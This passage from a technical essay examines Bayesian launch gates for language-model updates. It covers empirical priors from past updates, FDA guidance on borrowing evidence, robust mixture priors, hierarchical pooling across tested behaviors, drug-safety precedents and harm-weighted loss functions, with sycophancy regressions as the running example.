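If only 2.3% of updates are unacceptable, launching every update without testing produces few false passes. But the gate exists to catch those rare bad updates, and the prior can't be used to identify them. A developer that stopped testing would also stop adding to the record used to justify that decision.

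A very small test does little to shift a narrow prior. Suppose the developer collects 50 responses from each model, and 4 of the incumbent's and 6 of the candidate's are sycophantic. The observed regression is 4 points, twice the tolerance, with a standard error of about 6. The probability that the true regression exceeds the tolerance is about 60% under a flat prior but 2.8% under the narrow one, so with the narrow prior the candidate launches.

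The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, addresses this problem in its 2010 guidance on Bayesian device trials. It recommends calculating the probability of the desired conclusion from the prior alone and keeping that probability below the level the trial must reach. The running example fails this check because its prior gives a 97.7% probability that the regression is tolerable, and the gate requires only 95%. It would pass if the prior standard deviation were above 1.2 points.

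The guidance also recommends a minimum amount of information from the current trial, partly so that the researchers can check whether the prior was appropriate. Another check is to compare the number of patients "borrowed" through the prior with the number in the trial. If the borrowed number is larger, the prior may be too informative. The running example passes this check because the prior contributes 1,550 borrowed responses and the test collects 2,000 from each model. A test of 50 responses would fail badly. A developer with this prior could reasonably require at least 1,550 responses from each model, so that the new data count for at least half of the estimate.

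With a minimum sample size, the data can outweigh the prior, but the gate is still lenient. With 2,000 responses from each model, it passes any candidate with an observed regression of up to about 1.6 points, compared with 0.55 under a flat prior. A candidate whose true regression equals the tolerance would pass about one time in three, compared with one time in 20 under the non-inferiority test. This higher pass rate is acceptable only if such candidates are as rare as the prior implies.

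### How good the record has to be

Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, simulated what happens when the record of past experiments is small or biased. In the simulations, 70% of experiments had no effect on any of 10 metrics, and the other 30% affected all 10. They fitted a "no change plus normal" prior to records of 10 to 500 past experiments and used it to judge new ones. A false positive meant declaring the new version better on at least one metric when nothing had changed.

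| Record used to fit the prior | False positives per experiment |
|---|---|
| True values known | 6.8% |
| Representative, about 50 or more experiments | about 7% |
| Mixed with a program that has different effects | about 10% |
| Winners only | about 20% |

A representative record came close to ideal performance at about 30 to 50 experiments, although the estimates of the prior kept improving until about 200. The winners-only record stayed near 20% at every size. When experimenters keep only significant results, however many they keep, the fitted prior implies that almost every change has a real effect, so the next change needs less evidence to pass.

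These are simulated product experiments, judged by a rule different from an exceedance threshold. Still, their results are discouraging for the developer of a large language model, who may have very few comparable updates. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the regressions observed in five updates have a standard deviation of 1.33 points, as in the running example, a standard chi-squared calculation gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.7 points for the true standard deviation. The candidate would launch at some values in that interval and be blocked at others. With 50 updates, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the candidate would launch at every value in it.

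*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies selection bias in randomized experiments, also warns about estimating this variance from few results. It adds that shrinkage works badly for a result whose true effect is far from the rest, which in a launch gate could be the one harmful update.

Each way of lengthening the record has problems. Testing more behaviors per update doesn't replace testing more updates, because results from the same update are correlated. OpenAI's separate tests of small adjustments could in principle provide dozens of results, but a record of those tests would have made the April 2025 update look safer than it was, because the harm seems to have come from combining the adjustments.

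A prior built from past updates can also be too optimistic because teams often discard the results of candidates that never launched. Suppose the true regressions of all candidates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer keeps only the results that passed the non-inferiority test, about 60% of them. A normal prior fitted to those results has a mean of −1.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.1, which implies that 0.1% of candidates are unacceptable, when the real share is 16%. In the running example, the exceedance probability would be 0.3% instead of the correct 7.5%, and a candidate that should be blocked would launch. This problem is easy to avoid if the developer saves every candidate's evaluation results from the start, especially the bad ones.

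Training methods also change, so old updates may be a poor guide to the next one. Empirical Bayes assumes that past and future updates are exchangeable, meaning nobody could predict from the labels alone which ones will have larger regressions. That assumption is doubtful if the developer has just added a new reward signal. Schultzberg and Frånberg mention similar failures in product testing, for example when a team has used up its easiest improvements.

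Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, measured how much accuracy is lost by ignoring such differences, using 78 experiments from the online retailer ASOS. Compared with using no prior, a single prior for all the experiments reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by only 1.2%, while separate priors, each fitted to a group of similar experiments, reduced it by 27.2%. Li matched experiments by their size, traffic pattern over time and estimated effects. A developer might match model updates by base model and type of training. Matching works with 78 experiments to choose from, but a developer that has five past updates and keeps only the two most similar has almost no data left for fitting a prior.

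Another approach adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this reduced bias and gave more reliable intervals at Meta, even when the model's assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta has many past experiments to draw on, and no adjustment can supply information missing from a short record.

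Schultzberg and Frånberg advise programs with too few experiments not to use a fitted prior. That is probably the right default for most developers of large models when they make major updates. These developers can still use a wide prior, but in the running example a prior with a standard deviation of 3 points only lowers the exceedance probability from 12.8% to 10%. Developers that make frequent small updates and keep all their results have a better case for a narrow prior.

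### When the data contradict the prior

If the evaluation finds a regression of 4 points, with the same standard error of 0.88, the narrow prior implies that a result that bad or worse should occur about once in 750 updates. Either the evaluation was very unlucky or the update is unlike the earlier ones. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict.

The normal update formula handles this case poorly because it gives a surprising result the same weight, 0.56, as an ordinary one. The posterior mean is therefore 2.3 points, and the probability that the regression exceeds the tolerance is only 65%. The calculation still gives the candidate about a one-in-three chance of being acceptable, even though the developer measured a regression of twice the tolerance in a fairly large test.

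A robust mixture prior reduces this problem. The developer gives 90% of the prior weight to the narrow distribution and 10% to a much wider one with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 10% is the developer's probability, before testing, that the record of past updates doesn't apply to this one. The test data update these weights as well as the estimates. A 4-point result is about 17 times as probable under the wide component as under the narrow one, so the wide component's weight rises from 10% to 66%, and the exceedance probability becomes 87%.

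Another option is a prior with heavier tails. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work on A/B tests that used the t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but gives more probability to extreme values. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 point gives a regression above 4 points a probability of about 0.003%, while a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale gives it 1.4%.

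A developer can also discount old data in advance. A power prior raises the prior density to a power between 0 and 1. For a normal prior, a power of 0.5 doubles the variance, so a standard deviation of 1 point becomes about 1.4. This method is simple, but it discounts the old data by the same amount whether or not the new data agree with them.

The table gives the exceedance probability under each prior before any test, after the 1-point regression observed in the running example, and after a regression of 4 points.

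| Prior (standard deviations in points) | No test | 1 point | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 65% |
| Normal, 1.4 (discounted by half) | 7.9% | 4.3% | 88% |
| Normal, 3 | 25% | 10% | 98% |
| 90% normal, 1; 10% normal, 5 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 87% |
| t-distribution, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 7.0% | 2.8% | 91% |
| 70% no change; 30% normal, 1.8 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 94% |

With the mixture, the t-distribution or the discounted prior, the rule accepts the update in the running example but blocks an untested update at the 5% threshold. The developer can therefore still use the record of past updates, but has to run a test. The mixture blocks the untested update only narrowly, with an exceedance probability of 5.5%. It also blocks the candidate tested on 50 responses, with an exceedance probability of about 6.5%, compared with 2.8% under the narrow prior.

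The prior's shape also matters. The prior in the last row has the same overall standard deviation as the one in the first, and the two nearly agree about the running example, but after a 4-point regression they give 94% and 65%. A developer who knows only the standard deviation of past regressions can't tell which answer is closer to the truth. Choosing between them requires data on rare large regressions, which a short record may not contain.

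The decision rule would block the 4-point candidate at q = 0.05 under every prior in the table. The choice of prior matters more for a gate with several verdicts. Protom's thresholds would send the update to a human reviewer at a probability of 65% and block it at 87%.

The wide component of a mixture shouldn't be too wide. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) discusses a component with only as much information as a single observation. In the running example, its standard deviation would be about 39 points. A component that wide assigns very little probability near any particular value, including 4 points. The narrow component then keeps most of the weight, and the exceedance probability falls from 87% to 74%. At still greater widths, the probability returns to 65%, its value without the wide component.

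This is a version of Lindley's paradox, in which a very vague hypothesis loses to a specific one that fits the data badly. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that it arises when researchers widen the component while keeping its weight fixed. Choosing the weight and width together prevents it. For behavior rates, a sensible width is the size of the worst regression the developer considers realistic.

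### Testers' doubts as prior information

With a mixture prior, testers who have doubts about an update, as OpenAI's expert testers did about the GPT-4o update, can raise the probability that it is unlike the earlier ones.

In the running example, doubts would change little. The testers would have to raise the weight of the wide component from 10% to about 60% before the gate blocked the candidate, because 2,000 responses from each model have already shown a fairly ordinary result. Doubts matter far more for a behavior that nobody measured, such as sycophancy in April 2025, because the exceedance probability then comes entirely from the prior. Raising the weight from 10% to 20% moves that probability from 5.5% to 8.7%. Both values are above the threshold, which shows that the behavior needs to be evaluated.

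The FDA's 2010 guidance advises caution about priors based on expert opinion, because a trial's reviewers may not share the opinion. Testers who have seen the evaluation results will partly repeat them, which risks counting the same evidence twice. The developer should therefore record testers' opinions before they see the results. A team under pressure to launch could also use a confident expert's opinion to narrow the prior. One safeguard is to let opinions widen a prior but not narrow it, though this will wrongly block some additional updates.

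A language model can also supply the opinion behind a prior. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used a model's estimate of an AI system's accuracy as the starting point for predicting its answers on a benchmark. Before any answers were observed, this improved the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) from 0.250 to 0.221, but the benefit faded after about seven answers. A narrow prior on a small difference between two models can keep its influence for thousands of responses, so a mistake in it does more damage than a mistake in a rough guess about overall accuracy, which data soon outweigh.

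### The FDA's draft advice on priors

The most detailed official advice on such priors comes from medicine. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a nonbinding draft released in January 2026, also covers success criteria, but its longest section is about priors. One of its examples is Rebyota, a product that helps prevent *C. difficile* infections from recurring. The FDA approved it in 2022, based partly on an analysis that formally combined the results of its main trial with those of an earlier one.

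The draft asks companies to fix the prior in advance and to justify it with all the relevant evidence, including evidence that supports skepticism. They should explain why they left out any sources and show that they didn't select the most favorable studies. The draft also suggests that they sometimes decide how to borrow from other trials before seeing those trials' results. An AI developer could do the same by deciding which past updates count as comparable before looking at their regressions.

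Under the draft, the relevance of past data depends on how recent they are and whether the population or the measurement method has changed. For a language model, a change to the test prompts or the AI judge would count. The FDA suggests reanalyzing old data with the new method where possible, but warns that this can fit the analysis to chance results. A developer that has kept the old responses could rescore them all with the current judge, using instructions fixed beforehand.

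The draft also describes a medical version of the gate that passes untested updates. If a company used adult trial results at full strength as the prior for a trial in children, the adult data would usually meet the success criteria on their own and could overwhelm the children's results. The FDA usually considers it more reasonable to use a wider prior centered near the adult result. It discusses power priors and mixtures among the ways to do this, and asks companies to simulate how the analysis would behave if the prior and the new data disagreed.

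Borrowing from earlier trials usually raises the false positive rate above the conventional 2.5%. The FDA advises against using that increase to measure a prior's influence, partly because the calculation assumes the drug has no effect while the prior assumes it has one. It prefers measures such as the number of patients the prior is equivalent to. Those measures are reasonable when the earlier trials are clearly relevant, but an AI developer with a short record has less reason to rely on them alone. Unless it is confident in its prior, it should also estimate how often the gate would pass a candidate whose regression is just beyond the tolerance.

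Companies also have to explain why they need to borrow. Borrowing is usually considered for trials in children or in rare diseases, where patients are hard to find. By that standard, a developer has a weak case for a narrow prior if it could collect another 1,550 chat responses from each model, and a stronger case if it is testing expensive agents.

Finally, the FDA expects companies to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. In the running example, the developer would report that the candidate launches if the prior standard deviation is below about 1.5 points and fails if it is above that. With only five past updates, the developer couldn't tell which was the case.

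## Pooling evidence across behaviors

A developer usually tests an update on many behaviors at once, and the result for one can inform the estimate for another. If 19 behaviors barely changed, a large regression on the 20th is more likely to be noise than if the developer had tested only that behavior. A hierarchical model accounts for this, and it needs no priors from earlier launches because it uses the other behaviors in the same update for comparison.

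### The model and its main assumption

For behavior i, write dᵢ for the observed regression, s for its standard error and θᵢ for the true regression. The model has two levels:

- evaluation noise: dᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, s²)
- differences between behaviors: θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The group mean μ is the average true regression across behaviors, and the group spread τ is the standard deviation of the true regressions around it. If every behavior has the same standard error, the average of the observed regressions estimates μ, and their variance minus s² estimates τ². The posterior for each behavior then follows the earlier shrinkage formula, with the group mean in place of the prior mean:

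posterior mean = wdᵢ + (1 − w)μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

If the behaviors differ widely (τ is large), w is close to 1 and each behavior's estimate stays close to its own result. If τ is zero, every behavior gets the same estimate.

The model assumes that the behaviors are exchangeable, just as empirical Bayes assumes that past updates are, but this is often false. A developer who has just added a reward for thumbs-up ratings should expect sycophancy to move more than arithmetic errors. The formula also assumes independent noise. If one AI judge scores all 20 behaviors and is slightly too lenient toward the candidate's style, the error shifts the group mean, and pooling can't remove it.

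### Two invented results

Suppose the developer tests 20 behaviors, each with a standard error of 0.9 points, a tolerance of 2 points and q = 0.05.

Suppose one behavior shows a regression of 3.0 points. Under a flat prior, its exceedance probability is 87%, so the gate blocks the update. If the prior instead comes from a group with a mean of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, the weight on the behavior's own measurement is w = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.81) ≈ 0.31. The posterior then has a mean of 1.06 points and a standard deviation of 0.50. The exceedance probability falls to 3%, and the update launches.

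The large result could easily be luck. If the model is right, at least one of 20 behaviors would look this bad about 9% of the time. The result could also be real, in which case the gate offers little protection. With these group values, the gate passes any behavior with an observed regression of up to 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 without pooling. A behavior that was truly 3 points worse would pass about two-thirds of the time.

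Pooling can also make a behavior look worse. Suppose one behavior in another update shows a regression of only 0.4 points, but its group has a mean regression of 1.8 points and a spread of 0.5. Pooling raises the behavior's exceedance probability from 4% to 11%, and the gate blocks the update. A behavior in this group would need an observed *improvement* of about 0.4 points to pass. Blocking the update does little harm, because about a third of the behaviors in such a group truly exceed the tolerance and the update should fail anyway. But the higher probability could still mislead a developer who uses the results to decide which behaviors to retrain.

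Both calculations treat the group mean and spread as known, but the developer has only estimated them. With 20 behaviors, accounting for uncertainty about the mean makes little difference, raising the first probability from 3.0% to 3.7% and the second from 11% to 13%.

Uncertainty about the spread matters much more. With the mean fixed, the 3-point behavior fails the gate if the spread is above 0.64 points, just above the estimate of 0.6. The 95% interval for the spread, from a standard chi-squared calculation, runs from 0 to 1.3 points. Averaging over all possible spreads, weighted by how well each fits the 20 results, gives an exceedance probability of about 12%. The update therefore fails under the full calculation, although it passes under the simple formula. In the other example, the averaged probability is about 13%, and the update still fails.

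The 12% depends on a flat prior for the spread, and a prior favoring small spreads would lower it. The 20 results can't settle which prior is right, because nearly all the evidence for any real spread comes from the 3-point behavior itself. The other 19 behaviors vary about as much as they would from noise alone.

### What pooling gains

The best argument for pooling is that a gate with many separate tests blocks almost every update. Suppose an update leaves all 20 behaviors unchanged. Each behavior passes its own test about 72% of the time, so if the noise is independent, the whole update passes about once in 750 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with many slices. Without pooling, the developer would need about four times as many responses for every behavior to give the unchanged update a 95% chance of passing. A pooled gate with a group mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.6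 would pass it more than 99% of the time with the data already collected.

Xia, Ma and Carlin's *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials* recommends hierarchical models partly because they moderate extreme findings that are probably due to chance. They do, but they also moderate real outliers.

Advocates also present pooling as a replacement for multiple-testing corrections. Such corrections make the conclusion about one variable depend on how many others the investigator happened to test, which many Bayesians find hard to justify. A hierarchical model instead adjusts each estimate using the other results. This argument is reasonable when someone is searching a long list for harms, but it is much weaker for a launch gate that requires every behavior to pass, because that gate needs no correction for false passes.

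### Spotify's rule for many metrics

Spotify's rule for A/B tests relies on this fact and does no pooling. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, divide metrics into four types:

- Success metrics should improve. One significant improvement is enough, so the tests share the error rate between them.
- Guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a set margin. Every one has to pass a non-inferiority test, each at the full error rate.
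- Deterioration metrics must not show a significant decline. Spotify includes all success and guardrail metrics here too.
- Quality metrics check that the experiment itself worked, for example that the two groups have the expected sizes.

In one example, a team hopes to increase the minutes of music that users play. It uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case the extra music only replaces podcasts, and also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

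Guardrails do need a correction for false blocks, however. If a team has 20 guardrails and wants at most a 20% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless change, a simple, safe method is to allow each guardrail a 1% chance. By the usual sample-size formula, each test then needs about 2.5 times as much data as a single guardrail would. Spotify can often get that much data from its users, but a developer paying for long agent runs may not be able to afford it.

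Spotify's rule tests each guardrail alone, so good results elsewhere can't offset a bad one. It also tests for deterioration, so it would stop a change that causes a 1-point regression with a standard error of 0.3, because that regression is clearly greater than zero. An exceedance gate with a 2-point tolerance would allow the same change, because the regression is clearly within the tolerance.

Schultzberg and colleagues considered formal decision theory but rejected it as too hard for most experimenters, since Spotify has many teams working independently and can't give each one an expert. The same objection applies to hierarchical models, but it is weaker for a frontier developer that employs statisticians and makes a few major launches a year.

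A Bayesian gate has its own multiplicity problem, which pooling doesn't remove. Suppose each of 20 behaviors has an exceedance probability of 4%. All of them pass at q = 0.05, but if they are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one true regression exceeds the tolerance. A developer who cares about the whole update should compute this joint probability. It is easy to estimate by drawing all 20 regressions from the posterior many times and calculating the fraction of draws in which at least one exceeds the tolerance.

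### Berry and Berry's model for drug side effects

Medicine has the closest precedent. A clinical trial may record dozens of kinds of adverse event, most of them unrelated to the drug, and a few will look worse in the treatment group by chance. In 2004 the statisticians Scott Berry and Donald Berry proposed a hierarchical model for this problem. Carragher (2017), in *Detection of Safety Signals in Randomised Controlled Trials*, sets out its three levels. Adverse events are grouped by body system, such as the skin or the digestive system. Events in the same system share a distribution, and the means of those distributions share another. The parameters of that second distribution have priors.

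The model measures effects as log odds ratios, so zero means that the treatment made no difference. For event j in body system b,

θ_bj = 0 with probability π_b; otherwise θ_bj ~ Normal(μ_b, σ_b²).

The first part, called a point mass, gives a nonzero probability to "no effect at all". Having no effect is plausible for a vaccine and a list of unrelated symptoms, but less so for a retrained language model.

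Berry and Berry applied the model to a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that recorded 40 kinds of adverse event in eight body systems. *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, a set of lecture slides by Grieve, gives the results of fitting the model to these data with and without the point mass. The last two columns show the posterior probability that the vaccine increased the risk of the event.

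| Event | Vaccine group (of 148) | Control group (of 132) | Without point mass | With point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| Diarrhea | 24 | 10 | 0.987 | 0.52 |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.33 |
| Vomiting | 19 | 19 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The first four events in the table were significant at the 5% level in separate tests. Pooling without the point mass gives a probability above 95% that the vaccine increased each of these four events, and also fatigue. It gives a 70% probability that the vaccine increased vomiting, although vomiting was slightly less common in the vaccine group, because pooling raised the estimate for vomiting toward those of other events.

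With the point mass, only irritability stays above 95%. Grieve attributes the large drop for rash to inconsistent evidence within its body system, where several other skin problems showed little difference. Nobody knows the true effects, so we can't tell from the data whether this correction was right. But a measles-like rash is a medically plausible effect of a vaccine containing live measles virus, and a model that groups events only by body system doesn't take that into account.

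Shrinkage toward zero is less dangerous in a launch gate that requires evidence of safety than in a search that requires evidence of harm. A safety reviewer who flags only events with a probability of harm above 95% would drop rash, at 58%, from the list. A gate with a tolerance of zero and q = 0.05 would still block the launch, because 58% is far above 5%.

Simulations can test what the vaccine trial can't, because the researcher knows which effects are real. Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, simulated 500 trials with 45 kinds of adverse event, nine of which the treatment truly increased. That gives 4,500 real effects to find. With 450 patients in each group, the results were:

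| Method | False alarms | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 682 | 126 |
| Bonferroni correction | 12 | 1,242 |
| Pooling without the point mass | 582 | 8 |
| Berry and Berry's model | 9 | 197 |

Berry and Berry's model had about as few false alarms as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, and missed far fewer real effects. Pooling without the point mass produced almost as many false alarms as no correction at all. With a larger sample of 1,100 patients per group, its false alarms rose to 705. In one body system, the treatment increased only two of four events, and pooling probably raised the estimates for the other two. So a hierarchical structure alone doesn't solve the multiple-testing problem, and the results depend heavily on the shape of the group distribution.

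These results favor the grouped methods because the simulated effects clustered by body system. In similar simulations with independent events, Carragher found smaller differences between the methods. The 95% threshold for the Bayesian models was also arbitrary.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software published by the UK government's AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. They use it to compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The hierarchical model pulls each benchmark's estimate toward the average for its domain, and each domain's estimate toward the AI model's overall average. The authors argue that this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and that the comparison needs no multiple-testing correction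 because one hierarchical model estimates everything together.

The comparison is a weak test of either claim because the benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions, which left little noise to remove. The pooled estimates were close to the raw averages, and both methods found the same two differences between the models. Carragher's false-alarm counts also give reason to doubt that fitting everything together is always enough.

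With less data, the priors in *HiBayES* could matter a great deal. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior for the spread between domains had a scale of only 0.1, but thousands of questions easily outweighed it. With 20 questions per domain and a spread of 0.1, the shrinkage formula would give each domain's own result a weight of less than 5%.

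Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. That would be a poor launch rule, since a regression could pass only because the developer had tested the incumbent so little. Suppose the incumbent is sycophantic in 16 of 200 responses (8%) and the candidate in 210 of 2,000 (10.5%). The candidate's interval, roughly 9% to 12%, lies inside the incumbent's, roughly 5% to 12%, so the models would count as equivalent despite an observed regression of 2.5 percentage points.

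Pooling can reverse the apparent direction of a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether access to language models helped 153 beginners with laboratory work. On the main outcome, completing a sequence of three tasks, 4 of 77 people with AI access succeeded and 5 of 76 without it, a success ratio of 0.79, which slightly favors the group without AI. A model that pooled all five tasks in the study estimated the ratio for the same outcome at 1.32, which favors the group with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates are very uncertain.

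Hong and colleagues also tried other statistical models. These gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect but different estimates for individual tasks. This is a drawback for launch decisions, which depend more on reliable estimates for each behavior than on the average.

Published comparisons of a new model with its predecessor still rarely pool evidence across behaviors. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) uses Bayesian hierarchical regressions to compare a tutoring model with the version of Gemini it is based on, but only to account for repeated ratings by the same people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist toolkit for AI evaluations and leaves a Bayesian version for future work, though it acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small samples. None of this work tests whether pooling improves launch decisions.

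### Rare and severe behaviors

Pooling is most dangerous for behaviors that are both rare and severe. Suppose the incumbent gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of 2,000 responses and the candidate does so in 10 of 2,000. The regression is 0.4 percentage points, so it would pass a tolerance of 2 points. A developer might instead measure changes as log odds ratios, as Berry and Berry did. The observed odds ratio is about 5, and its logarithm is 1.61 with a standard error of 0.78.

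Now suppose the log odds ratios of all the tested behaviors have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that most behaviors become at most a fifth more or less common. The pooled estimate then gives the medical result a weight of only 0.06. Pooling reduces the estimated increase in the odds from fivefold to about 16%, and the probability that the odds have at least doubled falls from nearly 90% to about 0.2%. The normal approximation is rough with such small counts, but the problem is general, because rare behaviors have the noisiest estimates and pooling shrinks those the most. A mistake about a severe behavior also does far more harm than a mistake about tone. A loss function weighted by harm can account for this difference, but only if its probabilities are sensible.

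One solution is to pool only within groups of similar harms. A developer might use one group for flattery and false agreement, another for dangerous instructions and a third for errors in agent tasks. No grouping is entirely natural, though. Asking for missing information and recognizing emergencies both sound like health behaviors, but GPT-5.3 Instant improved on one and got worse on the other. Small groups also leave little data for estimating the spread. The choice of groups can change the verdict too. Carragher recounts that Berry and Berry's results changed materially when they moved one flagged adverse event to a different body system. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing any results.

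Another repair is to use a group distribution with heavier tails, such as the t-distribution or the mixture described earlier for past updates. Suppose 90% of behaviors come from the group with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.6, and 10% come from a wider distribution with the same mean and a spread of 3. The exceedance probability for the 3-point regression is then 36% instead of 3%, and the gate blocks the update. The exceedance probability for a 1-point regression is still only 0.6%.

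The table compares three gates for the 20-behavior evaluation, with the group values held fixed.

| Gate | Largest observed regression that passes (points) | Chance of passing an update with all 20 behaviors unchanged | Chance of passing a behavior truly 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.52 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Normal group distribution | 3.38 | >99% | 66% |
| Mixture with 10% outliers | 1.95 | 74% | 12% |

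The mixture is the better default because it keeps most of the benefit of pooling and removes most of the masking. But 20 behaviors would contain only about two outliers on average, far too few to estimate how common or how large outliers are, so the developer has to choose those values from past launches or judgment.

Critical behaviors should stay out of the pool. Drug safety works roughly this way. Grieve describes three tiers of adverse events: those the drug is suspected of causing, which get their own hypothesis tests; the many that trials record routinely; and rare, serious ones that appear in spontaneous reports. Berry and Berry designed their model for the routine tier.

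The number of extra responses is manageable if the list of critical behaviors is short. Suppose three of the 20 behaviors are critical and must each pass alone. Giving an unchanged candidate a 95% chance of passing all three takes about 2.9 times as many responses on those behaviors. If the other 17 stay in the pool with their existing data, the whole evaluation needs about a third as many responses as testing all 20 separately to the same standard.

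The list should include behaviors that the latest training change is likely to affect, even if they are not especially severe. For example, if an update adds a reward based on user ratings, the list should include sycophancy.

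## Loss functions weighted by harm

The 5% threshold used so far is a convention. A loss function replaces it with a judgment about how bad each possible result of launching or blocking the update would be. Someone has to assign each result a number, its loss, and the developer then chooses the decision with the lower expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the posterior.

### A threshold from two costs

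Suppose a false pass costs H, a false block costs B and correct decisions cost nothing. Write p for the exceedance probability. Launching is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B. The developer should launch if pH < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p < B/(B + H).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to assign a dollar value to the harm from sycophancy. A 5% threshold implies H = 19B. In the running example, the exceedance probability is 12.8% under the flat prior and 1.5% under the informative prior with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table applies three loss ratios to these probabilities.

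| If the behavior were | H | Launch if p is below | Flat prior (12.8%) | Informative prior (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mild problem of tone | 3B | 25% | launch | launch |
| Whatever a 5% threshold implies | 19B | 5% | block | launch |
| A grave behavior | 199B | 0.5% | block | block |

A developer who uses a 5% threshold for every behavior in effect treats a false pass as 19 times as bad as a false block for all of them, which few people would defend if they saw it written down.

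Schultzberg and Frånberg derive the same break-even point for A/B tests, and frequentists can use it too. With a flat prior, the exceedance probability equals the p-value of the non-inferiority test, so running that test at an error rate of 25% or 0.5% leads to the same decisions as the table's flat-prior column. Spotify engineers made a similar point in a 2026 post on why the company doesn't use Bayesian A/B tests. They think many teams could get most of the value of decision theory by choosing error rates based on the losses from wrong decisions, without changing their statistical methods.

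### Error rates for drugs, by disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) applied this idea to drug approval in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculating the error rates that would minimize expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate was 23.9% to 27.8%, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

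*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of this analysis, used fairly crude severity figures. It added each disease's deaths to its years lived with disability and divided the total by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of treatment scored 0.07 for every drug. By this measure, wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one.

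The optimal error rates also depend on assumptions unrelated to severity. The model penalizes delay, since every extra patient in a trial keeps a good drug off the market a little longer. It also assumes that each drug has a 50% chance of working. Raising that to 60% moves the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The ranking of diseases is more believable, and a developer could probably rank behaviors by severity with similar confidence long before it could defend a particular ratio.

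Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the model in reverse to find what sort of disease would make the conventional test optimal. With a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of approving a good drug, that test is optimal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. None of the 25 diseases they studied is that mild.

### The cliff at the tolerance

The two-cost formula is flawed because it assigns the same loss, H, to a regression of 2.1 points as to one of 10 points, and no loss to a regression of 1.9 points.

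Regulators use a standard test to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the brand-name version. *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998) showed that when the data are fairly precise, this test gives the same verdicts as an expected-loss rule whose loss jumps at the tolerance. A 5% error rate corresponds to a jump between losses in the ratio of 19 to 1.

He then kept the same extreme losses but replaced the jump between them with a gradual rise. Declaring two very different drugs equivalent was still 19 times as serious as denying that two identical drugs were. With a tolerance of 1 unit and a standard error of 0.2, the rule based on this smooth loss accepted observed differences of up to 0.98, while the standard test accepted them only up to 0.66. The two rules agree about clear cases, so the gap comes entirely from how they treat drugs whose difference is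 close to the tolerance.

Lindley didn't think his smooth curve was right either. He suspected that it rose too slowly and that a sensible loss would lie somewhere between it and the cliff. He suggested asking the people responsible for the decision to compare a value just above the tolerance with one just below it. For a launch gate, the question might be how much worse a regression of 2.5 points would be than one of 1.5. An answer of "somewhat worse" rules out a loss that jumps abruptly at the tolerance.

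### Linear, excess and convex loss

Three smoother losses are easy to compute. As before, θ is the true regression and t the tolerance.

- Linear loss is proportional to θ. Each extra point costs the same, and an improvement counts as a gain.
- Excess loss is max(θ − t, 0). It charges nothing up to the tolerance and then charges for each point beyond it.
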